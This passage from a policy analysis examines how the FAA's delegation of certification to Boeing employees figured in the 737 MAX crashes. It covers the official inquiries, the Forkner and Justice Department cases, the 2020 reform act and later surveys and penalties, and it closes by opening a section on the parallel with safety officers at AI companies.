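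In the settlement, Boeing agreed that the violations would count as part of its record, which the FAA can use to justify heavier penalties or even the suspension of a certificate. That provision might concern Boeing more than the money. Boeing also accepted that it had to prevent interference to remain qualified for the ODA. Losing the ODA would cost Boeing far more than any of these fines, but revoking it would be difficult because the FAA lacked the staff to take over the work.

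The South Carolina cases were about the 787, and the deferred penalties were for missing targets set in 2015. Neither punished Boeing for what it had failed to tell the FAA about the MAX. The Justice Department addressed that separately in a $2.5 billion settlement, which included a $244 million criminal fine. In November 2021, DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton (2021) asked the FAA what action it had taken itself. They also asked whether an authorized representative who had agreed to a three-year delay in fixing a cockpit alert that did not work on many MAX aircraft was still allowed to act for the agency.

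## Whether delegation caused the crashes

Boeing's designers created the flaw in MCAS by letting software that could repeatedly push the nose down depend on a single sensor. Delegation could have caused the crashes only indirectly, if a different approval process would have caught the flaw. The official inquiries reached different conclusions about this, partly because they addressed different questions. Accident investigators examined why two aircraft had crashed, while the inquiries in Washington examined why the FAA had approved the 737 MAX.

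### What the accident investigators found

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its October 2019 final report on Lion Air 610. Five concerned Boeing's design, its assumptions about pilots or the information it gave them. For example, Boeing had misjudged how crews would react to an MCAS failure and had accepted the single sensor partly for that reason. Three concerned maintenance. Someone had miscalibrated the replacement sensor during an earlier repair, the investigators could not confirm that mechanics had tested it properly after fitting it, and the previous crew had left important details out of the log. The ninth was how the pilots handled the emergency, including weaknesses that instructors had already noticed in training.

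The investigators did not include delegation among the nine factors, but they recommended that the FAA review how it decides how much to delegate and how it learns of design changes. Oversight of maintenance also failed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor because the company had not kept proper records or shown that it had the equipment and trained staff for its work.

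Ethiopia's investigators concluded in December 2022 that MCAS's repeated nose-down commands were the most probable cause of the second crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had contributed, but objected that the investigators had said too little about the crew. It argued that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedure that Boeing and the FAA had issued after the Lion Air crash. It also thought that something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor, while the Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault.

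Both sides had a stake in the findings. The Ethiopian investigators belonged to the transport ministry of a government that owns the airline, and the Americans were commenting on an American aircraft. But France's accident investigators, who had no American manufacturer to protect, also thought the Ethiopian report had neglected the crew's performance.

The crew of the flight before the Lion Air crash survived the same fault, but only the third pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, which shows how hard the fault was to diagnose. The Department of Transportation Special Committee reported that US flight data contained no case of runaway trim on a MAX, so the plane's record at US airlines does not show that American pilots would have coped better.

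Boeing and the FAA both assumed that a malfunctioning MCAS would look like a runaway stabilizer, an emergency that pilots train for. In its guidance, the FAA also assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. The shared assumption failed in the crashes, where the bad sensor data also set off other alarms. In September 2019, the US safety board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all of the alarms at once. An FAA engineer who shared Boeing's assumption could have approved MCAS just as readily as a Boeing representative.

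### Conflicting verdicts on the certification system

The House committee's Democratic staff blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture. They also concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. They called the crashes the culmination of a series of failures and did not treat delegation as the only cause.

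The special committee defended delegation and rejected the label "self-certification". It argued that delegation, with strict FAA oversight and legal protections for representatives, lets more experts check an aircraft against the agency's standards. It warned that radical changes could undermine the collaboration and expertise behind the United States' safety record.

The committee also pointed out that Congress had considered the same complaint in 1973. Representative Jack Brooks said that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board replied that the problems his agency had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the concept itself.

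This is a reasonable defense of well-supervised delegation, but Boeing's ODA was not well supervised. The committee relied on rules and reporting systems meant to protect representatives, and it did not investigate how well they had worked on the MAX. It did acknowledge that commercial and safety priorities could conflict, and it recommended that the FAA and industry address concerns about undue pressure.

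The special committee also concluded that the FAA had "acted appropriately" in deciding how involved to be in each part of the certification plan. Senator Maria Cantwell objected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* that this contradicted the Joint Authorities Technical Review. That international panel had found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's proposals independently. The panel's finding is more convincing on this point because it had examined the flight control system itself, which the special committee had not.

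Republicans on the House committee preferred the special committee's account. Their senior member, Sam Graves, said it "clearly dispels the narrative" that the certification system was broken, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. They did not endorse the Democratic staff's report that September, and Graves said the investigation had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

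Graves's criticism does not rebut the evidence in the internal emails and other company records that the staff found. But he had a point about their argument that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed regulatory system. The crashes show that something was missing from the rules or the way the FAA applied them, but they do not show that delegation was to blame.

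The Department of Transportation OIG reached a conclusion between these two. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. FAA guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

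If the inspector general was right, a representative could have done everything the FAA required and still approved a dangerous system. DeFazio said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". Giving representatives more independence would not have solved that problem if they had only checked whether the design met the rules.

### Capture or ignorance

The charge of regulatory capture fits some of the FAA's other decisions better than its handling of MCAS. In the disputes over rudder cables and lightning protection, managers knew their engineers disagreed with Boeing and accepted Boeing's position anyway. No inquiry found that managers had similarly overruled FAA engineers about MCAS. The engineers who might have objected did not know enough about it. Capture may have made the agency less inclined to ask questions, but that is harder to show than a decision to reject an engineer's advice.

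Academics disagreed about the FAA's relationship with industry well before the MAX. Mark Niles, a law professor, argued in *On the Hijacking of Agencies (and Airplanes)* (2002) that capture by industry helped explain the agency's weak regulation of airline security before the attacks of September 11, 2001. He was writing about security rules, not aircraft approvals, but if he was right, taking approvals back from company employees would not by itself free the FAA from industry influence.

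In *Trust and Technology* (2010), a study of how the FAA certifies aircraft, the sociologist John Downer argued that regulators cannot match the practical knowledge of the people who build a complex technology, and that they therefore have to leave many technical questions to those people and regulate by judging whom to trust. On this view, heavy delegation is not in itself a sign that industry has captured the regulator.

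Downer's argument fits the MCAS case better, because the FAA's main problem was that it did not know what Boeing knew. But it also makes the obstacles between Boeing's representatives and the FAA more serious, because a regulator that has to rely on trust needs people inside the company who will tell it when something is wrong. *The Boeing 737 MAX: Lessons for Engineering Ethics* (2020), by Joseph Herkert, Jason Borenstein and Keith Miller, similarly calls for engineers to have a stronger voice in large organizations.

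### Misleading the FAA directly

A company can also defeat oversight by misleading the regulator, even if nobody pressures a representative and the FAA has kept the decision for itself. Federal prosecutors alleged that Boeing misled the FAA over pilot training, which was an FAA decision.

On 30 March 2016, the MAX program's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speeds. Hours later, Forkner, the chief technical pilot, asked the FAA on Boeing's behalf to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the agency agreed. The House committee found that the FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

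A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. Prosecutors alleged that he had discovered the low-speed version of MCAS in a simulator in November 2016 and hidden it from the FAA's training specialists. At the time, he wrote to a colleague that he had lied to the regulators "unknowingly". His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of the four remaining charges, all for wire fraud.

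The acquittal means prosecutors did not prove fraud beyond a reasonable doubt, but it leaves open exactly what Forkner knew. The defense's account is plausible because important information about MCAS did not always reach people inside Boeing. Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. If Forkner's lawyers were right, the FAA was misinformed largely because Boeing's own staff were misinformed.

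### The case against Boeing

The Justice Department had already charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026). Boeing admitted responsibility in an agreement that let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions. Its admission did not bind the jury that reached a verdict in Forkner's case 14 months later.

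Relatives of the dead tried to overturn the agreement because the department had negotiated it without consulting them. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor considered whether they had the right to be consulted and ruled that the people killed were "crime victims", which under federal law means that the crime had directly and proximately harmed them (order in the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*). Boeing pleaded not guilty at a hearing the following January, despite its earlier admission. O'Connor then left the agreement in place because he found that he had no authority to change it.

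In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. The two sides negotiated a guilty plea, but O'Connor rejected it, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. A year later they reached a $1.1 billion settlement under which the department would drop the case. The department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment, according to Michigan Public (2025).

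O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal, he said the settlement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" but that he had no authority to block it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 and later declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore never stood trial, and no jury has decided whether the company deceived the FAA.

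O'Connor's 2022 ruling is the closest a court has come to finding that deception caused the crashes. He reasoned that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth about MCAS, the agency would have required better training, and foreign pilots would have received it too. The special committee found that some foreign authorities used the FAA's training reports as a basis for their own requirements, which supports the last step. The Fifth Circuit also wrote that "pilots' unfamiliarity" with changes to MCAS had caused the crashes, though only as background to a ruling about the families' rights.

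This explanation accounts for the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four months after Boeing and the FAA had issued a procedure for the problem. The explanation also omits the software's design, which would still have relied on one sensor even though better training might have helped both crews.

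### If the FAA had kept the MCAS work

The FAA kept the work for several years before delegating it late in the project, and in that time its staff did not identify the danger of relying on a single sensor.

FAA engineers might have found the problem with MCAS if the agency had kept the final approval. According to the House committee, Boeing did not reevaluate MCAS after the 2016 redesign or analyze what would happen if one or more parts failed. An FAA engineer who asked for that analysis would have learned that Boeing had not done it, but the outdated certification plans gave little reason to ask.

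The special committee reports that the FAA and Boeing flew the aircraft with MCAS working normally and with it inoperative. In the crashes, MCAS was active but responding to false data, a condition those tests did not cover. The rules did not require testing for a combination of mechanical and human failures, so FAA staff could have done every required test themselves without reproducing the conditions of either crash.

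The FAA decided on pilot training itself instead of delegating the decision to Boeing, which makes it a useful comparison. The agency's specialists were skeptical of Boeing's training plan and had no reason to fear a Boeing manager. They still approved training that did not mention MCAS, because they did not know how the system had changed.

The FAA's response to the Lion Air crash is another reason to doubt that delegation caused the crashes. By December 2018 the agency knew much more about MCAS, and it estimated in a risk analysis that the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, trusting that pilots would follow the new procedure. The circumstances differed from those of certification, but the decision shows that FAA control and better information did not guarantee caution.

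If the FAA had reviewed MCAS itself instead of delegating the work to Boeing, it would probably have had a better chance of catching the flaw. How much better is uncertain, because the FAA would still have depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed.

### If representatives had been free of pressure

There is less evidence that removing pressure would have prevented the crashes. Boeing's survey shows that pressure was a problem, but the House committee described no threats by managers over MCAS. When a representative asked how false sensor data would affect the software, the colleagues who explained the concern away may have sincerely believed that pilots would cope.

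Any representative who knew of other problems with MCAS may also have stayed silent without being pressured. Boeing told the committee that it had not been required to give the FAA its internal documents on MCAS. Even a representative who did not fear managers could have followed the same rules and reported nothing.

A more independent representative might have refused to let Boeing describe MCAS as part of an older system. But protecting representatives would not have removed the training promise or changed the decisions of the engineers who designed the software.

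Some representatives may have kept quiet about MCAS because they feared the consequences. People rarely record such fears in emails, so emails alone cannot rule this out. The survey makes this explanation plausible, but it is weak evidence about any particular decision.

### If representatives had been required to report what they knew

The record best supports requiring authorized representatives to report safety concerns to the FAA. At least four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. In June 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and false sensor data. The House committee found no evidence that any representative told the FAA about the test result or these concerns, though not all of these omissions broke FAA rules.

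The concerns that false data would activate MCAS repeatedly and that the pilots might respond too slowly came close to describing the accidents. The FAA could have had this information by June 2016, nine months before it certified the aircraft. Fixing the software then would have been far easier than after hundreds of MAX jets had entered service.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives this view some expert support. It thought that if FAA technical staff had been fully aware of how MCAS worked, they would probably have required an issue paper on its unusual use of the stabilizer. It believed the FAA's review of that issue would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The certification specialists who made this judgment had the benefit of hindsight, but they knew how the FAA normally handled new designs.

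A reporting duty could still have failed. The FAA might have accepted assurances from Boeing that pilots would cope, especially since its own guidance assumed a quick response. Its overworked engineers might have overlooked the warning among hundreds of other documents. A representative might also have considered a concern settled and not reported it. To be useful on the MAX, the rule would have had to cover safety concerns that colleagues had dismissed, as well as open disagreements.

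The warning would also have changed little unless it reached key FAA certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training. According to the inspector general's 2020 timeline, they did not know that Boeing had changed MCAS, although some FAA flight-test staff did.

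## Changes to the system after 2020 and their results

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) required manufacturers to tell the FAA about potentially dangerous systems on new airliners. It did not give authorized representatives the same duty, but they must now report interference with their work. The act also gave the FAA more control over who becomes a representative. Boeing moved its ODA unit away from the managers of its aircraft programs. Pressure on Boeing's representatives seems to have eased since then, but the company can still hurt their pay and careers. There is much less evidence on whether the FAA would now learn about a system like MCAS in time.

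### Telling the FAA about dangerous systems

When the FAA certified the MAX, key members of its staff did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more aggressive. Under the 2020 certification reform act, a company that applies for an airliner's type certificate must give the FAA "safety critical information", even if the agency has delegated the work. This includes:

- how a system works and can fail, if it can change the flight path without a command from the crew;
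- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any handling problem that the company needs software to correct before the aircraft meets the rules;
- safety assessments for systems whose failure could be that serious.

MCAS fits the first description. The company must also report any discovery or design change that would materially alter its earlier submissions, which would have covered the 2016 redesign. The act required the FAA to make companies list all known system changes in one document when they apply to amend a certificate. Boeing's application for the MAX had not listed MCAS separately. The FAA must also ensure that flight manuals describe any system that acts without a pilot's command, so it could no longer agree to leave MCAS out.

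The test pilot's slow response to MCAS in a simulator is a harder case. Boeing would have had to disclose the result if it had concluded that such a delay could be catastrophic. Boeing could have argued that one pilot's result in a simulator did not amount to such a conclusion by the company.

The FAA can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but only if the company committed it knowingly. Knowledge may be hard to prove at a company of Boeing's size. Even the MAX's chief project engineer said he had not known key facts about MCAS. If departments do not warn each other about a danger, the FAA may never hear of it, even though nobody knowingly hid anything.

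The disclosure duty became law immediately, but the FAA did not expect to issue guidance on it until 2022. Senator Maria Cantwell complained about the delay at a November 2021 hearing, whose transcript is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementation of Aviation Safety Reform* (2024).

### What the FAA can still delegate

The FAA delegated the safety documents for MCAS on the MAX without understanding the system. The act now bars the FAA from delegating the finding that a critical design feature complies with regulations until the agency has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behavior behind it. A feature is critical if its failure, alone or in combination with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic.

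This restricts when the FAA can delegate work, but not which work it can delegate. Once the agency has validated the assumptions, it can hand over the rest of the work, and it can skip the check if it decides the task is routine. The check would also have done little to protect the MAX if FAA engineers had relied on the agency's own four-second assumption about pilot response time. Congress addressed response times separately. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, manufacturers will have to show that they have used realistic response times, based on test data or other technical validation, once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations.

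Congress also stopped pushing the FAA to delegate more. A 2018 law had required the agency to "delegate fully" every function in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation gave it a reason not to. The 2020 act removed that requirement and the goal of "full utilization", according to the notes in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code.

Steve Dickson, then the head of the FAA, told the November 2021 hearing that the agency was delegating fewer responsibilities to manufacturers. The following year, however, Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reported that companies with ODAs routinely handled more than 90 percent of the certification work on airliners, as they had for decades. Both statements could be true, because a percentage of plans and documents gives trivial and vital items equal weight and would not show whether the FAA was keeping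 more of the important work.

Another provision aims to reduce pressure at its source. Until the FAA has decided what training pilots need, a manufacturer may not promise a customer a particular level of training without a clear disclaimer. It also may not offer financial incentives tied to that training. Boeing had done both on the MAX. Without such promises, engineers would have less reason to describe a new system as a small addition to an old one.

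### Choosing the representatives

Boeing had appointed its own representatives with minimal FAA involvement. Since 1 January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new representative at companies that design aircraft, engines or their parts. The company selects a candidate and applies to the FAA, which has 30 days to decide whether the person has the technical ability, knowledge and character for the work. The FAA cannot delegate this decision to the company.

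A company that meets certain conditions may put a candidate to work while the application is pending. If the FAA then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision the person made in the meantime. The act also required the FAA to check the qualifications of existing representatives at airliner manufacturers.

One reason for this scrutiny was concern about inexperience in the ODA unit. According to Gates in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*, many experienced engineers left Boeing during the pandemic, and the FAA complained in 2021 that the company was replacing them in the unit with younger employees who lacked the necessary expertise.

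The approval rule partly restores the older system of individual appointments, but Boeing still picks the candidates and pays them. The FAA may withdraw an approval at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate, and the representative cannot challenge the decision in court. This should make removals faster than under the older system, if the agency is willing to use its power.

At an April 2024 hearing, Senator Tammy Duckworth said that the FAA did not even investigate when a memo emerged showing that a representative had approved Boeing's plan to avoid using the name MCAS outside the company. Her remarks are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025).

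### A contact at the FAA

Boeing's guidelines had let representatives approach the FAA directly only with narrow technical questions. Under the act, neither the company nor the FAA may prohibit contact between representatives and FAA staff. At manufacturers of large airliners and their engines, the FAA must also assign safety advisers to the representatives who make findings of compliance. The advisers must keep in regular contact with these representatives, explain FAA policy to them and monitor how they apply it.

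By August 2022 the FAA had assigned a named contact to every representative at Boeing, according to Tom Galantowicz, the company's lead ODA administrator. This is probably the act's clearest practical benefit to the representatives. A representative whose colleagues dismissed a concern about false sensor data could now call that contact outside Boeing, and Boeing could not lawfully forbid the call.

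FAA advisers also need enough time to listen to the Boeing representatives they advise. Boeing's ODA unit had shrunk to about 1,000 people by 2022, but with the 24 engineers the FAA had in its Boeing oversight office in 2019, each adviser would still have had more than 40 representatives. Congress authorized $27 million a year from 2021 to 2023 for technical staff across the agency. That would pay for 150 people at about $180,000 each, the cost per employee implied by Elwell's 2019 estimate.

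The act requires the FAA to audit each ODA unit at least once every seven years. The agency's earlier policy was stricter, calling for a full technical audit every two years.

### Penalties and reports of interference

Before 2020, the rule against interference applied only to the company. The 2020 act makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a representative's work, and it lets the FAA fine the supervisor personally. A manager who would ignore a $1 million penalty against Boeing may take a much smaller personal fine more seriously.

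The act covers two kinds of interference. One is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the representative improperly. The other is giving the representative duties that conflict with work for the FAA. Persistent arguments from colleagues would not normally count, nor would an impossible deadline set politely by a manager. The FAA can still pursue some of these cases against Boeing under an older, broader rule that applies to the company, but it cannot pursue them against the individual under this provision.

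Representatives must promptly report interference to an office inside Boeing, which investigates and then sends the FAA each report, its findings and details of any action it has taken. The Columbian reported that in 2022 the FAA introduced policies requiring manufacturers to monitor for interference as well as investigate allegations.

A dispute that became public in April 2024 tested these arrangements. Two Boeing engineers acting for the FAA had disagreed with the company about how to do some of their work. According to the engineers' union, the FAA supported them, and Boeing gave both men poor performance reviews in mid-2023 (ArcaMax, *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*). One resigned, and the other appealed with the union's help.

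Boeing said it had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation or interference. It told the remaining engineer that his complaint did not meet the legal threshold. According to the union, SPEEA (2024), Boeing had to send the FAA a report on the case but refused to show it to the union, which filed a labor complaint. The FAA said it was investigating.

The FAA's support helped the representatives win the technical argument. But a poor review months later involves no threat or harassment and is hard to tie to a particular refusal. Whatever Boeing's motive, a colleague who heard about the case might decide that winning such an argument was bad for a career.

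### Appeals inside the FAA

The act also changed how the agency handles disputes like those over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. An FAA certification employee or the manufacturer can appeal a decision, and the associate administrator for aviation safety must explain the outcome in writing. During an appeal, senior officials may not discuss it privately with the company unless they disclose the conversation in the public record.

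These rules would have made it harder for management to answer the rudder-cable objections by saying it had followed procedure. The rules are less useful to authorized representatives, who cannot appeal in their own right.

Mike Dostert, the retired FAA engineer, had criticized the agency's managers to the Senate, but he told Gates in 2022 that he had seen more cultural progress at the FAA than at Boeing. He pointed out that the FAA had refused to rush the certification of the 777X and the largest MAX, and had halted 787 deliveries for more than a year.

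But FAA staff later told an expert panel that in some cases Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the agency's oversight team and the company's representatives, without consulting either. The panel did not date these cases, and its review went back to 2009, so some or all of them may have preceded the act.

### Boeing's reorganization

In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its ODA from its design engineers and business units. The ODA unit moved into the office of a new chief aerospace safety officer, who reported to the chief engineer. Boeing also grouped the representatives who did the most certification work under supervisors with regulatory experience. In principle, a manager who needed the aircraft certified would no longer decide raises for an engineer who had refused an approval.

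The following year, Boeing appointed an ombudsperson, whom it described as a neutral third party, to advise representatives about any concerns at work. It later offered Speak Up, an online reporting system it had set up in 2019, as another way to report undue pressure.

Boeing executives still led the new structure. Galantowicz led the ODA while serving as a chief safety officer at Boeing, much as Pasztor had held both kinds of role during the MAX's certification. Boeing also still paid its leaders mainly for things other than product safety, which accounted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus for 2022, according to the calculation in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

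### What the representatives reported

Between May and July 2021, while Boeing was reorganizing, the FAA interviewed 32 of the roughly 1,400 representatives. About 35 percent, or 11 people by BloombergQuint's calculation, raised concerns about their independence. They described pressure that was not always overt and could come from other engineers trying to stay on schedule, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it," one told the agency.

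Eleven people are enough to show that a problem remained, but too few to show how common it was. Even if the FAA had picked the 32 at random, the true share among all the representatives could plausibly have been anywhere from 20 to 50 percent. To gather more evidence, the agency planned an anonymous survey of the whole unit, which it announced to Boeing in a letter on 19 August, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

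In May 2022, Boeing had Integrity Lab, an outside firm, survey the representatives using questions developed with the FAA. The firm's founder, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, studies how organizations follow rules.

| Survey | Who took part | Reported pressure or interference | Worried about retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2019 | 60% of about 1,000 | 40% or 44% | 37% |
| FAA, 2021 | 32 of about 1,400 | 35% raised concerns about independence | No comparable figure |
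| Integrity Lab, 2022 | 71% of about 1,000 | 14% | 24% |

Aviation Week and Gates give different figures for pressure in 2019. The surveys do not form a reliable trend, although Boeing cited the fall between 2019 and 2022 as progress. Different organizations ran them and asked different questions, and the unit's membership had changed because many senior people left during the pandemic. The FAA's figure cannot be treated as a midpoint between the other two because it came from a small set of interviews about a wider range of concerns.

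The 2022 survey contains better evidence of change because each respondent compared the present with the past. About 49 percent thought interference was becoming less of a problem, 6 percent thought it was getting worse, and 45 percent saw no change. People who had left because of pressure could not answer.

Soltes said that respondents who reported interference most often cited old examples. He also said that about 20 percent of employees at large multinational companies typically fear retaliation, which would make 24 percent only slightly high. Dostert called 24 percent a terrible result, and he had the stronger argument. A level of fear that is normal at other companies is too high for these representatives, because one who keeps quiet may be the only person outside the design team who knows about a danger.

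### The expert panel of 2024

The 2020 act also ordered an independent review of companies that hold ODAs to design and build airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. Congress wanted the panel to start within 30 days, but it first met on 1 March 2023, more than two years late. Its 24 members were people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other companies with ODAs, as well as independent experts and a lawyer. One member, the aerospace engineer Javier de Luis, had a sister who died in the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

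The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analyzed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Each recommendation needed the support of 18 members, and nobody dissented. That makes the report stronger evidence than most earlier inquiries, which had narrower membership or access. However, Boeing marked its documents as proprietary, so the panel could not publish their contents, and some employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

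The panel concluded that Boeing's reorganization had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still use salary decisions and furlough rankings (the order of temporary layoffs) against a representative. Some representatives said their assignments changed without their request or their managers behaved differently after they raised concerns. Others told the panel they had not received a raise they expected, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

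Part of the problem was that Boeing had not finished the reorganization. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, despite the change "on paper". Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. The company's annual audits of representatives' work for the FAA involved the supervisors who controlled the representatives' pay and careers, so the same manager as before could still judge the work of an engineer shown as independent on the new organization chart.

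The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how its changes had affected the ODA unit. Boeing provided none, and the panel inferred that the company was not actively monitoring the changes. Employees also had little faith in the new reporting channels. Many doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not always enter the concerns into the company's safety system. In some cases, managers who decided their employees' pay and promotions could also investigate those employees' complaints.

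Representatives outside Boeing's main factories in Washington state felt less supported. Boeing and the FAA were also losing experienced people. The panel thought that Boeing had enough representatives for the time being, but that senior ones had less time to train others, which could lead to poorer certification plans and test reports.

The panel heard that representatives had good relationships with FAA staff, but that the agency sometimes asked them for information about suppliers, quality control or aircraft already in service. It recommended that the FAA stop pressing them for information outside their delegated work, which complicates the argument that representatives should tell the FAA everything they know. The recommendation is reasonable because Boeing itself has a duty to report such matters, and colleagues may tell representatives less if they see them as informants. But a strict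 reading could recreate the old problem by giving representatives a reason not to report a danger outside their assigned task. A rule could protect them from requests for general information about Boeing while still letting them report any serious safety concern.

The panel had given Boeing six months to produce a plan. Michael Whitaker, who then led the FAA, cut this to 90 days.

### The proposed fine of 2025

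On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA (2025) said it had found hundreds of breaches of quality procedures at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton and at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing had also presented two aircraft for airworthiness certificates when they were not fit to fly.

In the most relevant allegation, a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX that the representative had decided did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The alleged pressure came at least two years after Boeing had begun to separate the unit from its business managers. A single alleged incident is little evidence of how common such pressure was, but this one closely resembles what the FAA had alleged in South Carolina. It also shows why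 changing who supervises representatives is not enough, since anyone on the factory floor with a delivery to make can still pressure them.

The FAA said it had sought the maximum fines the law allowed, but the total was again far less than Boeing was thought to make on a single MAX, and only part of it was for interference. The fines were against Boeing, which had 30 days to respond. The new personal penalty for interference would not have applied if the employee was not a supervisor.

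Schedule pressure also affected Boeing employees who were not representatives. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that in a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees, only 47 percent agreed that such pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. Some of the other respondents may have been neutral, and the result is not comparable with the surveys of representatives.

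### Renewing the ODA and returning certificate authority

The FAA has to renew Boeing's ODA periodically and can demand changes when it does. In June 2022 it renewed the authorization for three years instead of the usual five, and told Boeing to make sure that nobody interfered with representatives, even when their concerns threatened a schedule or budget. The shorter term brought the next review forward, but it was a mild sanction because Boeing could keep doing the delegated work. Boeing still held delegated authority after the three years ended, and the FAA gave it more work in September 2025.

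That work was issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing needs one for each aircraft before delivery.

| Date | Who issued airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA took over for all new MAX aircraft after the second crash |
| 2022 | The FAA took over for the 787 as well, because of production problems |
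| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA began taking turns, a week at a time |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing took over again for all new MAX and 787 aircraft |

The FAA restored some of Boeing's authority in the same month that it accused a Boeing employee of pressuring a representative to approve a noncompliant MAX. The alleged violations were at least 19 months old, which makes the two decisions easier to reconcile. But the allegation concerned the kind of judgment that the FAA was about to entrust to Boeing again.

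The alternating weeks let the agency compare Boeing's representatives with government inspectors. If the representatives had been passing aircraft that the inspectors would have rejected, the two groups should have found different numbers or kinds of defects. The FAA said their findings were similar (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). It restored Boeing's full authority after an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The comparison is better evidence than a survey because it concerns what representatives did. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so managers had a strong reason not to interfere with the representatives during the trial.

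In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in midair. The aircraft was only a few months old, so the FAA, not Boeing, had issued its certificate. Taking that authority away from Boeing had not prevented a serious manufacturing error, which showed the limits of a final inspection. Bryan Bedford, who headed the FAA when it later returned the authority, argued that inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. That is a sensible use of their time if the agency does reassign them.

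FAA control of these certificates also would not have stopped the crashes of 2018 and 2019. The flaw was in the approved design of MCAS, so an inspector who checked each new MAX against that design would have found that it matched. For the same reason, the return of this authority in 2026 provides little evidence about whether Boeing's representatives can be trusted with the design of its next aircraft.

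The FAA kept other controls over production. After the door plug failure, it limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, then raised the limit in steps to 47 by summer 2026. That November, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could start deliveries from a new 737 assembly line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

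## Lessons for safety officers in AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models also rely on their own employees to judge whether a product is safe enough to release. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, which sets rules for testing these models and deciding whether the company may train, use or release them. Like Boeing's authorized representatives, the safety officers and committees who apply these rules are paid by an employer that may lose money if they refuse approval. Unlike those representatives, they act only for the company, because no US agency certifies AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft.

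### Earlier comparisons with Boeing

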